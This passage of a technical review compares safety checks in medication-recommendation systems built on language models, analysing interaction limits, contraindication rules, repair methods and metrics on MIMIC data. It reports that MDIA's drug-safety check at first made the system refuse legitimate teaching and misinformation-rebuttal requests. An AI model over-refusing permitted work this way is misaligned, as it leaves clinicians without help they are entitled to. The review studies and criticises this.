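where the divisor is the number of pairs in the set. DrugBank supplies the interactions. A minor one has a weight of 0.1, a moderate one 0.4 and a severe one 1.0, and pairs without an interaction count as 0. The set passes if Ψ is at most 0.5.

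This ceiling is very loose. If every pair in a set had a moderate interaction, Ψ would be 0.4 and the set would pass. SEMPA prescribes about 20 drugs per patient, which make 190 pairs, and 95 of those could be severe without the score exceeding the limit. Because Ψ is an average, adding drugs can also hide a dangerous pair. Two drugs with a severe interaction score 1.0 and fail, but adding a third drug that interacts with neither lowers the score to 0.33, and all three pass.

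SEMPA's own tests suggest that the limit rarely has any effect. When Jiang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1.0 on 200 patients, the share of interacting pairs stayed between 1.2% and 1.9% with no clear trend, and a limit of 1.0 can't exclude any set. Without the rules, about 1.8% of pairs interacted. If that figure uses the same interaction list as the rules, the average score was at most 0.018, far below a limit of 0.5.

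The contraindication rule is stricter. Each diagnosis has a list of proteins that drugs should not act on, and the program removes any drug known to target a listed protein, regardless of prior use or benefit. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they compiled the lists.

Such a rule suits cases where the drug's action causes the harm. For example, beta blockers can narrow the airways of people with asthma by blocking a receptor in the lungs. The rule doesn't work for metformin in kidney disease, where the danger is that the body can't clear the drug. It can also be too broad. Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can damage weak kidneys by blocking the cyclooxygenase enzymes, so a builder might add these enzymes to the list for kidney disease. But aspirin blocks them too, so the rule would then remove low-dose aspirin for a patient with kidney disease and a heart attack.

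When a set fails, the program repairs it greedily, removing one drug at a time without looking ahead. It takes a violating pair, removes the drug with the lower relevance score, and repeats until the set passes. The debate produces at most 30 drugs, so there can be at most 30 removals. The limit applies to the average of the whole set, but the paper doesn't define which pairs count as violating.

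For the invented patient, suppose the critic misses everything and DrugBank rates heparin with aspirin as severe. His six drugs make 15 pairs and only one is rated severe, so Ψ is 1/15, or 0.067, and the set passes. Unless someone had written a protein list for metformin, it passes too, and the rules return all six drugs unchanged.

Lowering the ceiling to 0.05 would make the program remove heparin or aspirin, whichever had the lower relevance score, but it would still miss the problem with metformin. The relevance score also does not measure safety or need. In a worked example of a patient with weak kidneys, ketorolac, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys, scored slightly higher than acetaminophen (0.70 against 0.69).

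That case also shows that SEMPA makes most of its safety changes during the debate, before the rules are applied. The patient is a 71-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and moderate kidney disease. The proposer's first draft had 22 drugs, including metformin and ketorolac. The critic objected to both and pointed out that the list had two beta blockers. The proposer replaced metformin with insulin and dropped ketorolac because acetaminophen was already on the list. Later it swapped the blood thinner warfarin for apixaban to reduce the risk of bleeding. The debate ended with nine drugs, and the rules changed none of them.

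The critic's objections to metformin, ketorolac and warfarin depended on DrugBank text from the retrieval step, and they disappeared when Jiang and colleagues removed it. The critic can still misinterpret such text. It called metformin contraindicated at a kidney function (eGFR) of 38, but the US label sets the contraindication below 30 and advises only against starting the drug between 30 and 45. This patient already took it at home. His low blood pressure and acute heart failure, which the critic also mentioned, were better reasons to stop it.

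The debate also did not cover the patient's recorded rash from sulfonamides, although the final list includes furosemide, which is a sulfonamide. Keeping furosemide is defensible because patients who react to sulfonamide antibiotics rarely react to it, but a check against recorded allergies would have flagged it.

Jiang and colleagues examined 23 cases in which SEMPA agreed poorly with the recorded prescription. In eight of them, the critic had warned of kidney or liver damage and the proposer dropped a whole class of drugs instead of lowering a dose. They suggest adding dose adjustment as an action, and acknowledge that the ceiling is the same for every patient, although a safe limit depends on age, frailty and organ function.

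SEMPA initially took 38.7 seconds per patient. The system rewrites its own instructions after comparing its better and worse cases. Once the instructions had stabilized, the debates were shorter and the time fell to 24.1 seconds. SafeDrug, an older neural recommender, takes 0.4 seconds.

### Sending a drug back for replacement

A filter that only deletes drugs can leave a condition untreated. PRISMATIC (Ling, Lu and Chen, 2026), which was tested on admission notes from MIMIC-IV, instead sends unsafe prescriptions back to the model that wrote them. One agent drafts a list of named drugs with doses. A safety agent checks it for drug interactions, conflicts with the patient's conditions or allergies, and doses outside the accepted range, while another agent looks for untreated complaints and duplicate drugs. If the safety agent reports a violation, the drafting agent replaces the offending drug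 and keeps the rest of the list. The agents then check the new list.

Replacement drugs must be rechecked because they can bring their own interactions. In the paper's opening example, a 67-year-old man takes warfarin and has muscle pain. A conventional analysis suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and keeps him on simvastatin, a possible cause of the pain. PRISMATIC's final list has acetaminophen and rosuvastatin instead. Both are reasonable choices, but rosuvastatin and regular use of acetaminophen can strengthen warfarin's effect, and rosuvastatin's US label advises closer monitoring of clotting. Whether this list counts as free of interactions depends on the source used to check it.

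Ling and colleagues write the safety agent's constraints in mathematical notation, as if a function returned 1 for an interacting pair, but they don't name a database or any other source for the check. They state that all the agents use the same base model for their reasoning, for example GPT-4o. The agents also have what the paper calls knowledge bases, but these hold lessons from comparing the system's earlier prescriptions with the recorded ones. The safety agent therefore appears to rely on the base model's own knowledge, so a gap in that model's knowledge of a drug can affect both the draft and the check. The paper also doesn't name the interaction list used for its safety scores.

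An evaluation agent combines the safety agent's criticisms with all the others into one weighted score, then decides whether to accept the prescription or start another round. In principle, good coverage could outweigh a reported interaction. The system also adjusts the weights over time by comparing its output with recorded prescriptions and giving more weight to whatever it gets wrong most often. Ling and colleagues report that the weight on interactions stayed high, but a hospital would find it hard to state in advance which violations the system will accept.

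*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower check of whether regulators have banned or withdrawn a drug. One agent answers a multiple-choice question about treatment, and another extracts the drug it chose. An auditing agent then searches the web for regulatory action against that drug. If the auditing agent rejects the drug, the first agent tries again with that drug added to a list of exclusions. It can retry up to three times, and if no safe option remains, the system refuses to recommend anything.

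That gives the loop a clear ending, and it cut recommendations of such drugs by about half across the models tested. But a model still has to interpret the search results. If the search finds nothing, the auditor treats the drug as safe, much as SafeRx-Agent treats a pair missing from its tables. In a separate test without the auditing loop, GPT-5.3 recommended the painkiller rofecoxib even though its search results showed that the drug had been withdrawn.

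A filter can replace drugs without a language model. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method as a baseline on MIMIC-III. The method starts with a recommender's highest-scoring drugs and removes the lower-scoring drug from an interacting pair, repeating this until the set is within an interaction limit. It then adds the highest-scoring excluded drugs that keep the set within the limit, until the set is back to its original size.

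The method always stays within the limit, but it chooses the new drug by its overall score, regardless of what the removed drug was treating, so it could replace a diabetes drug with a laxative. Because it removes drugs one at a time, it can also discard a drug that a better combination would have kept, so Agarwal and colleagues propose choosing the set jointly.

### MDIA: refusing or warning

MDIA (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) answers clinicians' questions and drafts documents for them, so it often has no drug set to edit. Instead, it compares the drugs in a request with a short table of dangerous combinations of a drug and a patient's condition, including loperamide with fever, anti-inflammatory painkillers with bleeding in the gut, ACE inhibitors (blood pressure drugs) with pregnancy, and beta blockers with severe asthma. The paper lists no entries for pairs of drugs or for metformin with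 kidney disease.

When MDIA finds a match in its table, it either refuses or, if refusal would be too strong, adds a warning to the document. One example is a request to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. The fever suggests an infection, and loperamide can make some infections worse by slowing the gut. MDIA writes the warning in the language of the leaflet, which in one case was Kiswahili. The drug remains in the document, so the reader has to act on the warning.

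This check runs before MDIA writes the document, and a separate step reviews the finished text for safety and format. The check consists largely of about 150 lines of instructions to the model, so it relies on the model to recognise the match and apply the rule, with no program enforcing it.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco at first ran the check on every type of request, and the system began refusing legitimate ones that mentioned a drug, such as requests for teaching material or for replies to medical misinformation. In a trial on 50 tasks from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' requests, the system's score fell by 13.8 percentage points.

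Cruz and Rey-Blanco then limited the check to documents that tell someone what to take, such as translated prescriptions, discharge handouts and clinical notes, and exempted discussion and education. They credit the limited check with a gain of 2.2 points on all 525 tasks. They put the random error at about 7 points for 50 tasks and 2.2 points for 525, so the earlier loss is about twice the error and the gain is about equal to it. Another of their changes gained 3.4 points in a trial on 50 tasks but lost 2.5 on the full benchmark. The over-refusals are more convincing than the gain because they have a plain explanation.

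Two other placements of the check also lowered the score. When the system was forced to call its drug-safety tool first, it used up effort it needed for gathering evidence. A separate safety reviewer placed after the intake step failed because its output overwrote the information that the later steps needed.

### Who decides, and what is guaranteed

| Design | What finds the problem | Who or what decides | Can it replace a drug? | What the output guarantees |
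|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRx-Agent | Lookup in yes-or-no tables | One model call | Not in the published algorithm | Nothing, as the model can keep any flagged drug |
| SEMPA | Critic, then interaction and protein lists | Model, then fixed rules | Only during the debate | No drug that acts on a listed protein, and an average severity of at most 0.5 |
| PRISMATIC | Safety agent, with no named database | Evaluation agent | Yes | Nothing |
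| Trust but Verify | Web search | Auditing agent | Yes, with up to three retries | Nothing if the auditor misses a ban |
| Greedy removal with refill | Interaction table | Fixed rule | Yes, by score | Listed interactions within the limit |
| MDIA | Short table in the model's instructions | Model | No, it refuses or warns | Nothing |

Only a fixed rule can guarantee anything about the output, and that guarantee is only as good as the table and limit the rule uses. SEMPA's interaction limit does provide a guarantee, but a weak one. A strict rule based on SafeRx-Agent's tables would guarantee more, but it would do harm by breaking up combinations that doctors chose on purpose.

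A model's judgement makes more sense for these ambiguous flags, provided the model can see the diagnoses. A fixed rule would be safer for the few combinations that are almost never justified, such as isotretinoin (an acne drug that causes severe birth defects) in pregnancy. A program could always block the drug in those cases, and a model or clinician could review all other flags. None of these systems divides the work that way. MDIA has a suitable short list but relies on the model to apply it, and SafeRx-Agent sends every flag to the same call, whether it concerns a routine pair or a drug that could cause serious harm.

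## Choosing the whole drug set under an interaction limit

Greedy removal with refill resolves one interacting pair at a time, so a series of sensible removals can leave a worse drug set than the best one the interaction limit allows. Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with one that chooses all the drugs at once.

### How removing one drug at a time goes wrong

Suppose a recommender scores four drugs: A 0.90, B 0.80, C 0.75 and D 0.50. A interacts with B and with C. The system must propose two drugs, and the limit allows no interactions. There are six possible sets:

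| Set | Total score | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.70 | 1 |
| A and C | 1.65 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.55 | 0 |
| A and D | 1.40 | 0 |
| B and D | 1.30 | 0 |
| C and D | 1.25 | 0 |

The greedy method starts with the two highest-scoring drugs, A and B. They interact, so it removes B. A also rules out C, the third-highest, so the method adds D and stops at 1.40. The best permitted set is B and C, at 1.55, which the method misses because it keeps A.

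A more careful rule removes the drug with the most interactions in the current set. It makes the same mistake here. C isn't in the starting set, so A and B have one interaction each, and the rule breaks the tie by score and removes B.

Swapping one drug at a time afterwards doesn't help either. Replacing A with B or C lowers the total to 1.30 or 1.25, and replacing D with B or C brings back an interaction. To get from A and D to B and C, the method would have to change both drugs in one step.

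This kind of error has many more chances to occur in real drug lists. The lists in Agarwal and colleagues' test had about 27 drugs each, and a typical list contained dozens of interacting pairs. Removing one drug can resolve several interactions at once, when keeping it would mean removing several others.

### The integer program

Agarwal and colleagues write the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each drug i, the variable xᵢ is 1 if the set includes the drug and 0 if it doesn't. For each interacting pair, yᵢⱼ is 1 if the set includes both drugs. The inputs are a score sᵢ for each drug, the number of drugs K, and the interaction budget B, the largest number of interacting pairs the set may contain.

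Maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ, subject to:

- Σ xᵢ = K, so the set has exactly K drugs
- Σ yᵢⱼ ≤ B, so it has at most B interacting pairs
- yᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1 for each interacting pair
- yᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ for each interacting pair

The constraints make yᵢⱼ at least 1 if the set includes both drugs i and j, and at most 0 if it includes only one or neither. The sum of these variables is therefore exactly the number of interacting pairs in the set. In the four-drug example the interaction limit is 0, so choosing drugs A and B would exceed it, and the best remaining solution is B and C.

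Fixing the set size K stops a method from meeting the limit by proposing fewer drugs. It also makes the set's total score a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. If each drug's score is a well-calibrated probability that the doctors prescribed it, the total is the expected number of correct drugs in the set. For a given patient and a fixed K, more correct drugs always means a higher Jaccard similarity.

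The chosen drug set can depend on the scale of the scores. If drug A's probability were 0.99, adding probabilities would still give B and C the higher total (1.55 against 1.49). Adding log-odds, which grow very large as a probability approaches 1, would instead put A and D ahead (4.60 against 2.48). Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated their test with log-odds, probabilities and ranks, and the integer program beat the best repair method on all three.

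Finding the best set is hard in principle, since there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 27 drugs out of 151. An integer-programming solver avoids trying them all by discarding whole groups of sets that can't beat the best one found so far. Agarwal and colleagues used a free solver, HiGHS, which proved in every case that it had found the best set. They don't report how long the solver took.

*Debiased, Longitudinal and Coordinated Drug Recommendation through Multi-Visit Clinic Records* (2022) coordinates the whole drug set by turning each interaction into a logical condition that at least one of the two drugs be left out. Finding a set that meets all these conditions is easy, because the empty set always does, but finding the best one is much harder. Sun, Xie and colleagues used a shortcut that tends to keep the drugs with higher probabilities.

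On MIMIC-III, this step cut the pairwise DDI rate from 7.74% to 5.97%, and Jaccard hardly changed (0.5240 to 0.5220). Drug sets that met every condition would contain no interacting pairs, so the published system probably enforced only some of the conditions.

SEMPA's final step also looks for the highest-scoring drug set within a limit, but Jiang and colleagues use greedy repair. SEMPA's drafts have at most 30 drugs, so an exact solver could probably handle the problem by trying each set size in turn.

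### The test on MIMIC-III

To isolate the effect of the selection step, Agarwal and colleagues took all the scores from one existing model, which they left unchanged. The model is the classifier from FLAME, the system introduced in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025). It is a medical language model with 8 billion parameters that reads a patient's record and answers yes or no for each candidate drug. The score is its confidence in "yes" over "no". Agarwal and colleagues left out FLAME's second stage, which edits the finished list.

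The test used 151 drugs and a yes-or-no interaction table, drawn from TWOSIDES, that marks 1,425 pairs as interacting. Agarwal and colleagues divided about 14,000 visits into training, validation and test sets, with no patient in more than one. They fixed all settings on the training set, checked the result on the validation set and ran the test set once.

For each patient, K was the number of drugs whose calibrated probability passed a threshold, 26.78 on average. Every method had to return K drugs. The methods were greedy repair, degree-aware repair (which removes the drug with the most interactions in the set), degree-aware repair followed by single swaps, and the integer program.

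Agarwal and colleagues set limits of 13.6%, 10% and 8% on the share of drug pairs that could interact. A set of 27 drugs has 351 pairs, so these limits allow about 48, 35 and 28 interacting pairs. The loosest limit is close to ordinary practice, since the FLAME paper reports a rate of 13.69% in recorded MIMIC-III prescriptions.

| Jaccard on the test set | Limit 13.6% | Limit 10% | Limit 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
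| Greedy repair | 0.4107 | 0.3920 | 0.3790 |
| Degree-aware repair | 0.4155 | 0.4035 | 0.3937 |
| Degree-aware repair with swaps | 0.4186 | 0.4062 | 0.3963 |
| Integer program | 0.4207 | 0.4112 | 0.4027 |

The integer program had the highest Jaccard at every limit, and its lead grew as the limit tightened. It led repair with swaps by 0.0021 at the loosest limit (95% confidence interval 0.0010 to 0.0031), 0.0050 at the middle one (0.0036 to 0.0063) and 0.0064 at the strictest (0.0049 to 0.0078). At the strictest limit, it led degree-aware repair without swaps by 0.0090 (0.0074 to 0.0106). The differences were nearly the same on the validation set.

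The intervals come from resampling patients, so they rule out a lucky draw. Agarwal and colleagues tested only one model at one hospital, and the intervals don't show what would happen with others.

Most of the improvement over greedy repair doesn't need an integer program. At the strictest interaction limit, the gap between greedy repair and the integer program was 0.0237. Counting interactions before choosing which drug to remove closed 0.0147 of that gap, swaps closed another 0.0026, and the integer program closed the last 0.0064. A builder would get about 60% of the benefit by changing only which drug the filter removes.

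At the 8% limit, degree-aware repair ended with an interaction rate of 7.38% and the integer program with 7.54%, so comparing them at the same limit slightly favours the integer program. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran ten limits between 14% and 2% and compared the integer program with repair plus swaps at equal rates. The integer program still led, by 0.0017 when 12% of pairs interacted, 0.0041 at 10%, 0.0058 at 8% and 0.0051 at 6%, though its lead stopped growing at the strict end.

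These differences are small compared with the effect of better patient information. Agarwal and colleagues gave the classifier only coded data, without the details FLAME can take from clinical notes. In FLAME's tests, leaving out the notes cut Jaccard from 0.4836 to 0.4104, a drop more than ten times the integer program's largest lead over repair with swaps.

### What a tighter limit costs

All four methods lost accuracy as the limit tightened. Between the loosest and strictest limits, the integer program's Jaccard fell by 0.018 and greedy repair's by 0.032. Agarwal and colleagues also counted the drugs each method changed at the strictest limit. Before repair, a set contained an average of 15.2 correct drugs, meaning drugs the doctors had prescribed. The net loss in the table is the number of correct drugs a method removed minus the number of correct drugs it added while refilling the set.

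| Average per patient at the 8% limit | Correct drugs removed | Correct drugs added | Net loss of correct drugs | Incorrect drugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 2.042 | 0.810 | 1.232 | 1.829 |
| Degree-aware repair | 1.500 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 1.385 |
| Degree-aware repair with swaps | 1.427 | 0.693 | 0.734 | 1.458 |
| Integer program | 1.359 | 0.799 | 0.560 | 2.049 |

Greedy repair lost about 8% of the correct drugs, and the integer program lost just under 4%. The integer program kept about two more correct drugs for every three patients than greedy repair did, and one more for every six patients than repair plus swaps.

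Greedy repair was hardly better than chance at choosing which drugs to remove. About 57% of the drugs in the original sets were correct, meaning that the doctors had ordered them, and so were 53% of the drugs greedy repair removed. The integer program did best, but 40% of the drugs it removed were also correct.

The repaired sets had fewer listed interactions. Agarwal and colleagues don't report the interaction rate before repair, but the FLAME paper gives 13.36% for the classifier's own lists, which were shorter. If the rate was similar here, a set of 27 drugs had about 47 interacting pairs before repair and about 26 after. The integer program would then have removed about 20 interacting pairs per set, with a net loss of roughly half a correct drug.

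The value of that trade-off depends on which interactions the program removes. It treats all 1,425 pairs alike, so it can keep dangerous pairs among its 28 permitted interactions while breaking up harmless ones. It also counts every correct drug equally, and omitting a laxative has the same effect on Jaccard as omitting heparin after a heart attack.

The table is also a doubtful guide to what doctors should avoid. It marks 12.6% of the 11,325 possible pairs among the 151 drugs as interacting. The rate in recorded prescriptions is 13.69%, so doctors choose marked pairs slightly more often than random selection would. A limit of 8% pushes the drug sets well below both rates.

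A percentage limit is also hard to interpret without knowing which interaction table it uses. For recorded MIMIC-III prescriptions, Sun and colleagues report an interaction rate of 7.54%, and the rate under Wang and colleagues' table is about 25%. The two figures come from different patients and drug codes as well as different tables. An 8% limit would be slightly above the average for recorded prescriptions under Sun and colleagues' table, but it would force changes to many prescriptions under Wang and colleagues' table.

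Because the set size is fixed, a method must also add a drug whenever it removes one, and most of the additions weren't in the recorded prescription. At the strictest limit, the integer program added about 3.4 drugs per patient, of which 2.6 were incorrect. A fixed size makes the comparison between methods fair, but a hospital has no reason to keep a list at 27 drugs, and some of the replacements could be unnecessary treatment.

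An integer program could also include constraints unrelated to interactions. A contraindication concerns one drug, so a builder could set that drug's variable to 0 before solving, which would exclude metformin for the invented patient in the first section. Another constraint could require at least one diabetes drug, so that the program couldn't replace metformin with a laxative. A third could fix x at 1 for drugs the patient must continue. Agarwal and colleagues tested none of these constraints and say that their drug sets aren't necessarily clinically safe. Each constraint would also need reliable data, such as a table of which drugs treat which diagnoses.

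### A penalty instead of a fixed limit

A builder can also subtract a penalty from a drug set's score for each interacting pair. In the four-drug example, with a penalty of 0.10 per pair, A and B score 1.70 − 0.10 = 1.60 and B and C score 1.55, so the system chooses A and B despite their interaction. With a penalty of 0.20, A and B score 1.50, so the system chooses B and C. The penalty sets how much extra predicted benefit justifies an interaction, and it can vary from pair to pair.

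Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, use this approach in a recommender that combines prescribing patterns from many hospitals with the habits of the hospital treating the patient. They tested it on 90,545 intensive-care records from 149 US hospitals in eICU, a public dataset. Their system first narrows the choice to 60 candidate drugs, and then looks for the set Y with the highest value of

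S(Y) = Σ log p(m) + log p(size of Y) − λ₁ Σ sev(u,v) × (1 − ρ(u,v)) − λ₂ Red(Y)

The first term adds up the log-probabilities of the drugs in the set. The second rewards sets whose size is likely for this patient. The third penalises each interacting pair according to its severity (sev), and reduces the penalty if doctors often give the two drugs together (measured by ρ). The last penalises redundant drugs from the same therapeutic category. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

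As an example with invented numbers, suppose heparin with aspirin has a severity of 1.0 and a ρ of 0.9, because doctors routinely combine them after a heart attack. The penalty is 1.0 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, before multiplying by the weight λ₁. An equally severe pair that doctors almost never combine, with a ρ of 0.05, has a penalty of 0.95. The yes-or-no table in Agarwal and colleagues' test would count each pair as one interaction.

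The redundancy penalty addresses another weakness of summing separate scores. FLAME's classifier rates each drug independently, so it sometimes proposed piperacillin alongside other antibiotics that have much the same effect. The integer program restricts such pairs only when the drugs interact.

Common practice is useful evidence that doctors consider a combination acceptable, but it doesn't prove the combination is safe. US doctors have often prescribed opioid painkillers with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, although together they can stop a patient's breathing. A formula that lowers the interaction penalty for common pairs would lower it for this one. The reduction is also the same for every patient. If ρ is high because heparin and aspirin are standard after a heart attack, the formula lowers their penalty just as much for someone with a bleeding ulcer. A rare but appropriate combination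 keeps almost its full penalty.

A penalty also sets no upper limit on interactions, so the system can keep any interaction, however severe, if the predicted benefit is large enough. How often this happens depends on the weight λ₁. Xiao and colleagues don't report its value or explain how they search the candidates for the best set.

The formula also depends heavily on the size term. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra drug usually lowers the first term, and without the size term the empty set would score highest. An error in the predicted size could therefore remove a needed drug even if it has no interactions.

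HEM-Med's drug sets had a pairwise DDI rate of 8.31%, compared with 11.66% in the recorded prescriptions. Without the interaction-aware selection step, the rate rose to 12.54% and Jaccard fell from 0.3246 to 0.2840. This suggests the step improved both safety and accuracy, whereas tighter limits always reduced accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' test.

The comparison probably changes more than the interaction penalty. Xiao and colleagues don't say what replaced the selection step, and removing it may also have removed the size and redundancy terms, which could improve accuracy without affecting interactions. PRAUC, which measures how well the system ranks drugs, also fell from 0.416 to 0.363. It normally depends on the drugs' scores, not on the final selection, so the change may have affected the scores too. A test that varied only λ₁ would show how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

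## How much the check improves measured safety

Researchers have tested two of these systems with and without their safety checks: SafeRx-Agent (Wang and colleagues) and SEMPA (Jiang and colleagues). SafeRx-Agent's filter lowered its interaction score on MIMIC-IV by 12% to 47%, depending on the language model, but most of that drop could come from shorter drug lists. The filter's effect on contraindications was larger and harder to attribute to shorter lists. SEMPA's final rules made almost no measurable difference.

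### The measures

Three of the common measures start with a score for each patient, which researchers then average over all visits:

- Pairwise DDI rate = interacting pairs in the proposed set ÷ all pairs in the proposed set
- Reference-normalised DDI score = interacting pairs in the proposed set ÷ all pairs in the recorded prescription, capped at 1
- Reference-normalised contraindication score = contraindicated drug-diagnosis combinations in the proposed set ÷ (number of recorded drugs × number of diagnoses), capped at 1

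A fourth measure, used by Ling and colleagues, is the share of prescriptions with no interacting pair. Agarwal and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues use the pairwise DDI rate. Wang and colleagues use the two reference-normalised scores, which they call DDI-B and Contra-B when they calculate them from yes-or-no tables.

These measures can differ widely, as the invented patient from the first section shows. His five recorded drugs make 10 pairs, the six proposed drugs make 15, and he has three diagnoses. The lookup returns one interaction (heparin with aspirin) and one contraindication (metformin).

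| Measure | Six proposed drugs | After removing metformin | After removing metformin and heparin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DDI rate | 1/15 = 6.7% | 1/10 = 10% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Reference-normalised DDI score | 1/10 = 10% | 1/10 = 10% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Reference-normalised contraindication score | 1/15 = 6.7% | 0/15 = 0% | 0/15 = 0% |
| Free of interactions? | No | No | Yes |

Removing metformin is the right decision, but it raises the pairwise DDI rate from 6.7% to 10% because the list still has one interaction and now has fewer drug pairs. Every measure is best in the last column, even though the patient there no longer gets a standard treatment for his heart attack.

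Wang and colleagues chose the recorded prescription as the denominator to prevent this dilution. Adding drugs that interact with nothing can lower the pairwise DDI rate but not the reference-normalised score. However, deleting a drug can only lower the reference-normalised score or leave it unchanged, and an empty list scores a perfect 0. A filter that mostly deletes drugs will therefore improve the score almost automatically.

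The score is also unstable for patients with short prescriptions. If a patient has two recorded drugs, they make one pair, so a single interaction among eight proposed drugs raises the score to its maximum of 1.

Ling and colleagues report that 99.20% of PRISMATIC's prescriptions have no interaction. This measure depends heavily on how many drugs are prescribed and which interactions the table includes. If each pair in a nine-drug list had an independent 8% chance of interacting, only about 5% of such lists would be free of interactions. At 30%, the rate Wang and colleagues found in recorded MIMIC-IV prescriptions, about three in a million would be. Real pairs aren't independent, but the gap between these estimates and PRISMATIC's figure is so large that a narrower interaction table, shorter prescriptions or both must explain much of it. The measure also counts a prescription with one mild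 interaction the same as one with twenty severe interactions.

*MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation systems, counts only drug pairs rated major or contraindicated in its pairwise interaction rate. For conflicts with the patient's conditions, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers in advanced kidney disease, it divides the number of offending drugs by the number of proposed drugs. With this formula, the invented patient's metformin gives a score of 1/6, or 17%, compared with 6.7% by Wang and colleagues' formula. Contraindication rates from papers that use different formulas therefore aren't comparable, even when the tables agree.

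Xiao and colleagues combine accuracy and safety in a metric called SafeScore. They average Jaccard, PRAUC and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), then multiply the result by 1 minus the DDI rate. Cutting the DDI rate from 12% to 8% raises SafeScore by only about 5%, the same as a 5% relative gain in average accuracy, so SafeScore rankings mostly reflect accuracy.

### SafeRx-Agent with and without its filter

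Wang and colleagues define DDI-B in two incompatible ways. In the caption above their safety results, it is the fraction of cases with at least one interaction, while in their appendix it is the reference-normalised formula. The results fit the appendix definition better. With the open model Gemma3-27B, DDI-B was 0.67 before the filter. If this were the share of cases with an interaction, the system would have skipped the safety call in about a third of cases because it had nothing to check, but it averaged 1.0 calls per case. The figures below therefore use the appendix definition.

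| MIMIC-IV | DDI-B without filter | DDI-B with filter | Contra-B without filter | Contra-B with filter | Drugs without filter | Drugs with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5340 | 0.2819 | 0.0078 | 0.0028 | 8.71 | 6.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9096 | 0.7981 | 0.0076 | 0.0030 | 15.80 | 14.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5262 | 0.3585 | 0.0044 | 0.0037 | 7.38 | 6.51 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.6683 | 0.3695 | 0.0086 | 0.0030 | 9.65 | 6.79 |

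The doctors' recorded prescriptions had a DDI-B of 0.3013, a Contra-B of 0.0043 and an average of 9.17 drugs. After the filter, all four models had lower values than the doctors' prescriptions for contraindications, but only GPT-5.2 had a lower value for interactions.

The contraindication scores look tiny because they are divided by the number of drug-diagnosis pairs, which is large. Wang and colleagues don't report the average number of diagnoses, but a patient with nine recorded drugs and 15 diagnoses would have 135 pairs. For patients like that, GPT-5.2's score of 0.0078 would mean about one listed contraindication per patient, and 0.0028 would mean about one for every three patients. The filter removed 2.5 drugs per patient, so it must have removed most of them because of interactions.

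Wang and colleagues developed their prompts on MIMIC-IV and reused them on MIMIC-III, where DDI-B fell from 0.58 to 0.44 with GPT-5.2, from 0.97 to 0.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.74 to 0.39 with Qwen3-32B and from 0.82 to 0.37 with Gemma3-27B. All four stayed above the recorded prescriptions' 0.25. Contra-B fell to 0.0006 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0.0000 with the other three, compared with 0.0023 for the recorded prescriptions.

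OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this test. A better model may propose fewer unsafe combinations, leaving fewer for the filter to catch, or it may make better decisions about the flags. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the filter lowered both kinds of risk in all eight cases, but it brought the lists closer to the length of the recorded prescriptions in only three (Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both datasets and Gemma3-27B on MIMIC-III). In the other five, it moved them further from that length, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the filter brings them closer. GPT-5.2's MIMIC-IV lists, for example, went from about half a drug shorter than the recorded prescriptions to three drugs shorter.

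The table's row for Qwen3-32B with the filter on MIMIC-IV needs particular caution. Wang and colleagues also report a weighted interaction score, which counts each interacting pair as between 0 and 1 depending on how often reports mention it. Under their formulas, this score can't exceed the yes-or-no score, which counts each interacting pair as 1. But for this row the weighted score is 0.3758 and the yes-or-no score is 0.3585, so at least one of these figures, or the description of the tables, must be wrong.

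The size of the improvement also depends on how safe the recommendations are before filtering. Wang and colleagues adapted RareAgents, a system in which simulated specialists discuss a patient and can see drug and interaction data as they do so. With GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV, RareAgents had a Contra-B of 0.0030, nearly as low as SafeRx-Agent's after the filter, and proposed an average of 9.61 drugs to SafeRx-Agent's 6.18. On MIMIC-III, a plain GPT-5.2 prompt with no safety check had a Contra-B of 0.0010, compared with 0.0050 for SafeRx-Agent before its filter. On that dataset, the filter was partly removing contraindicated drugs that a simpler prompt would not have proposed.

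### How much is due to shorter lists

Suppose the filter had ignored the interaction table and deleted drugs at random. Every interacting pair would then have had the same chance of surviving as any other pair, so the number of interactions would have fallen in proportion to the number of pairs. A list of K drugs has K(K − 1)/2 pairs. GPT-5.2's lists on MIMIC-IV shrank from 8.71 drugs to 6.18, so the share of pairs left is

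(6.18 × 5.18) ÷ (8.71 × 7.71) = 0.48

Random deletion would have left about 48% of the interactions. The filter left GPT-5.2's DDI-B at 53% of its earlier value, so it did no better than random deletion.

Contraindications involve one drug at a time, so random deletion would have cut them in proportion to the number of drugs. GPT-5.2 kept 71% of its drugs, but its Contra-B fell to 36% of its earlier value. The same calculation for every model gives:

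| After the filter, compared with before | Drug pairs left | DDI-B left | Drugs left | Contra-B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, GPT-5.2 | 48% | 53% | 71% | 36% |
| MIMIC-IV, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 88% | 91% | 39% |
| MIMIC-IV, Qwen3-32B | 76% | 68% | 88% | 84% |
| MIMIC-IV, Gemma3-27B | 47% | 55% | 70% | 35% |
| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.2 | 63% | 76% | 82% | 0% |
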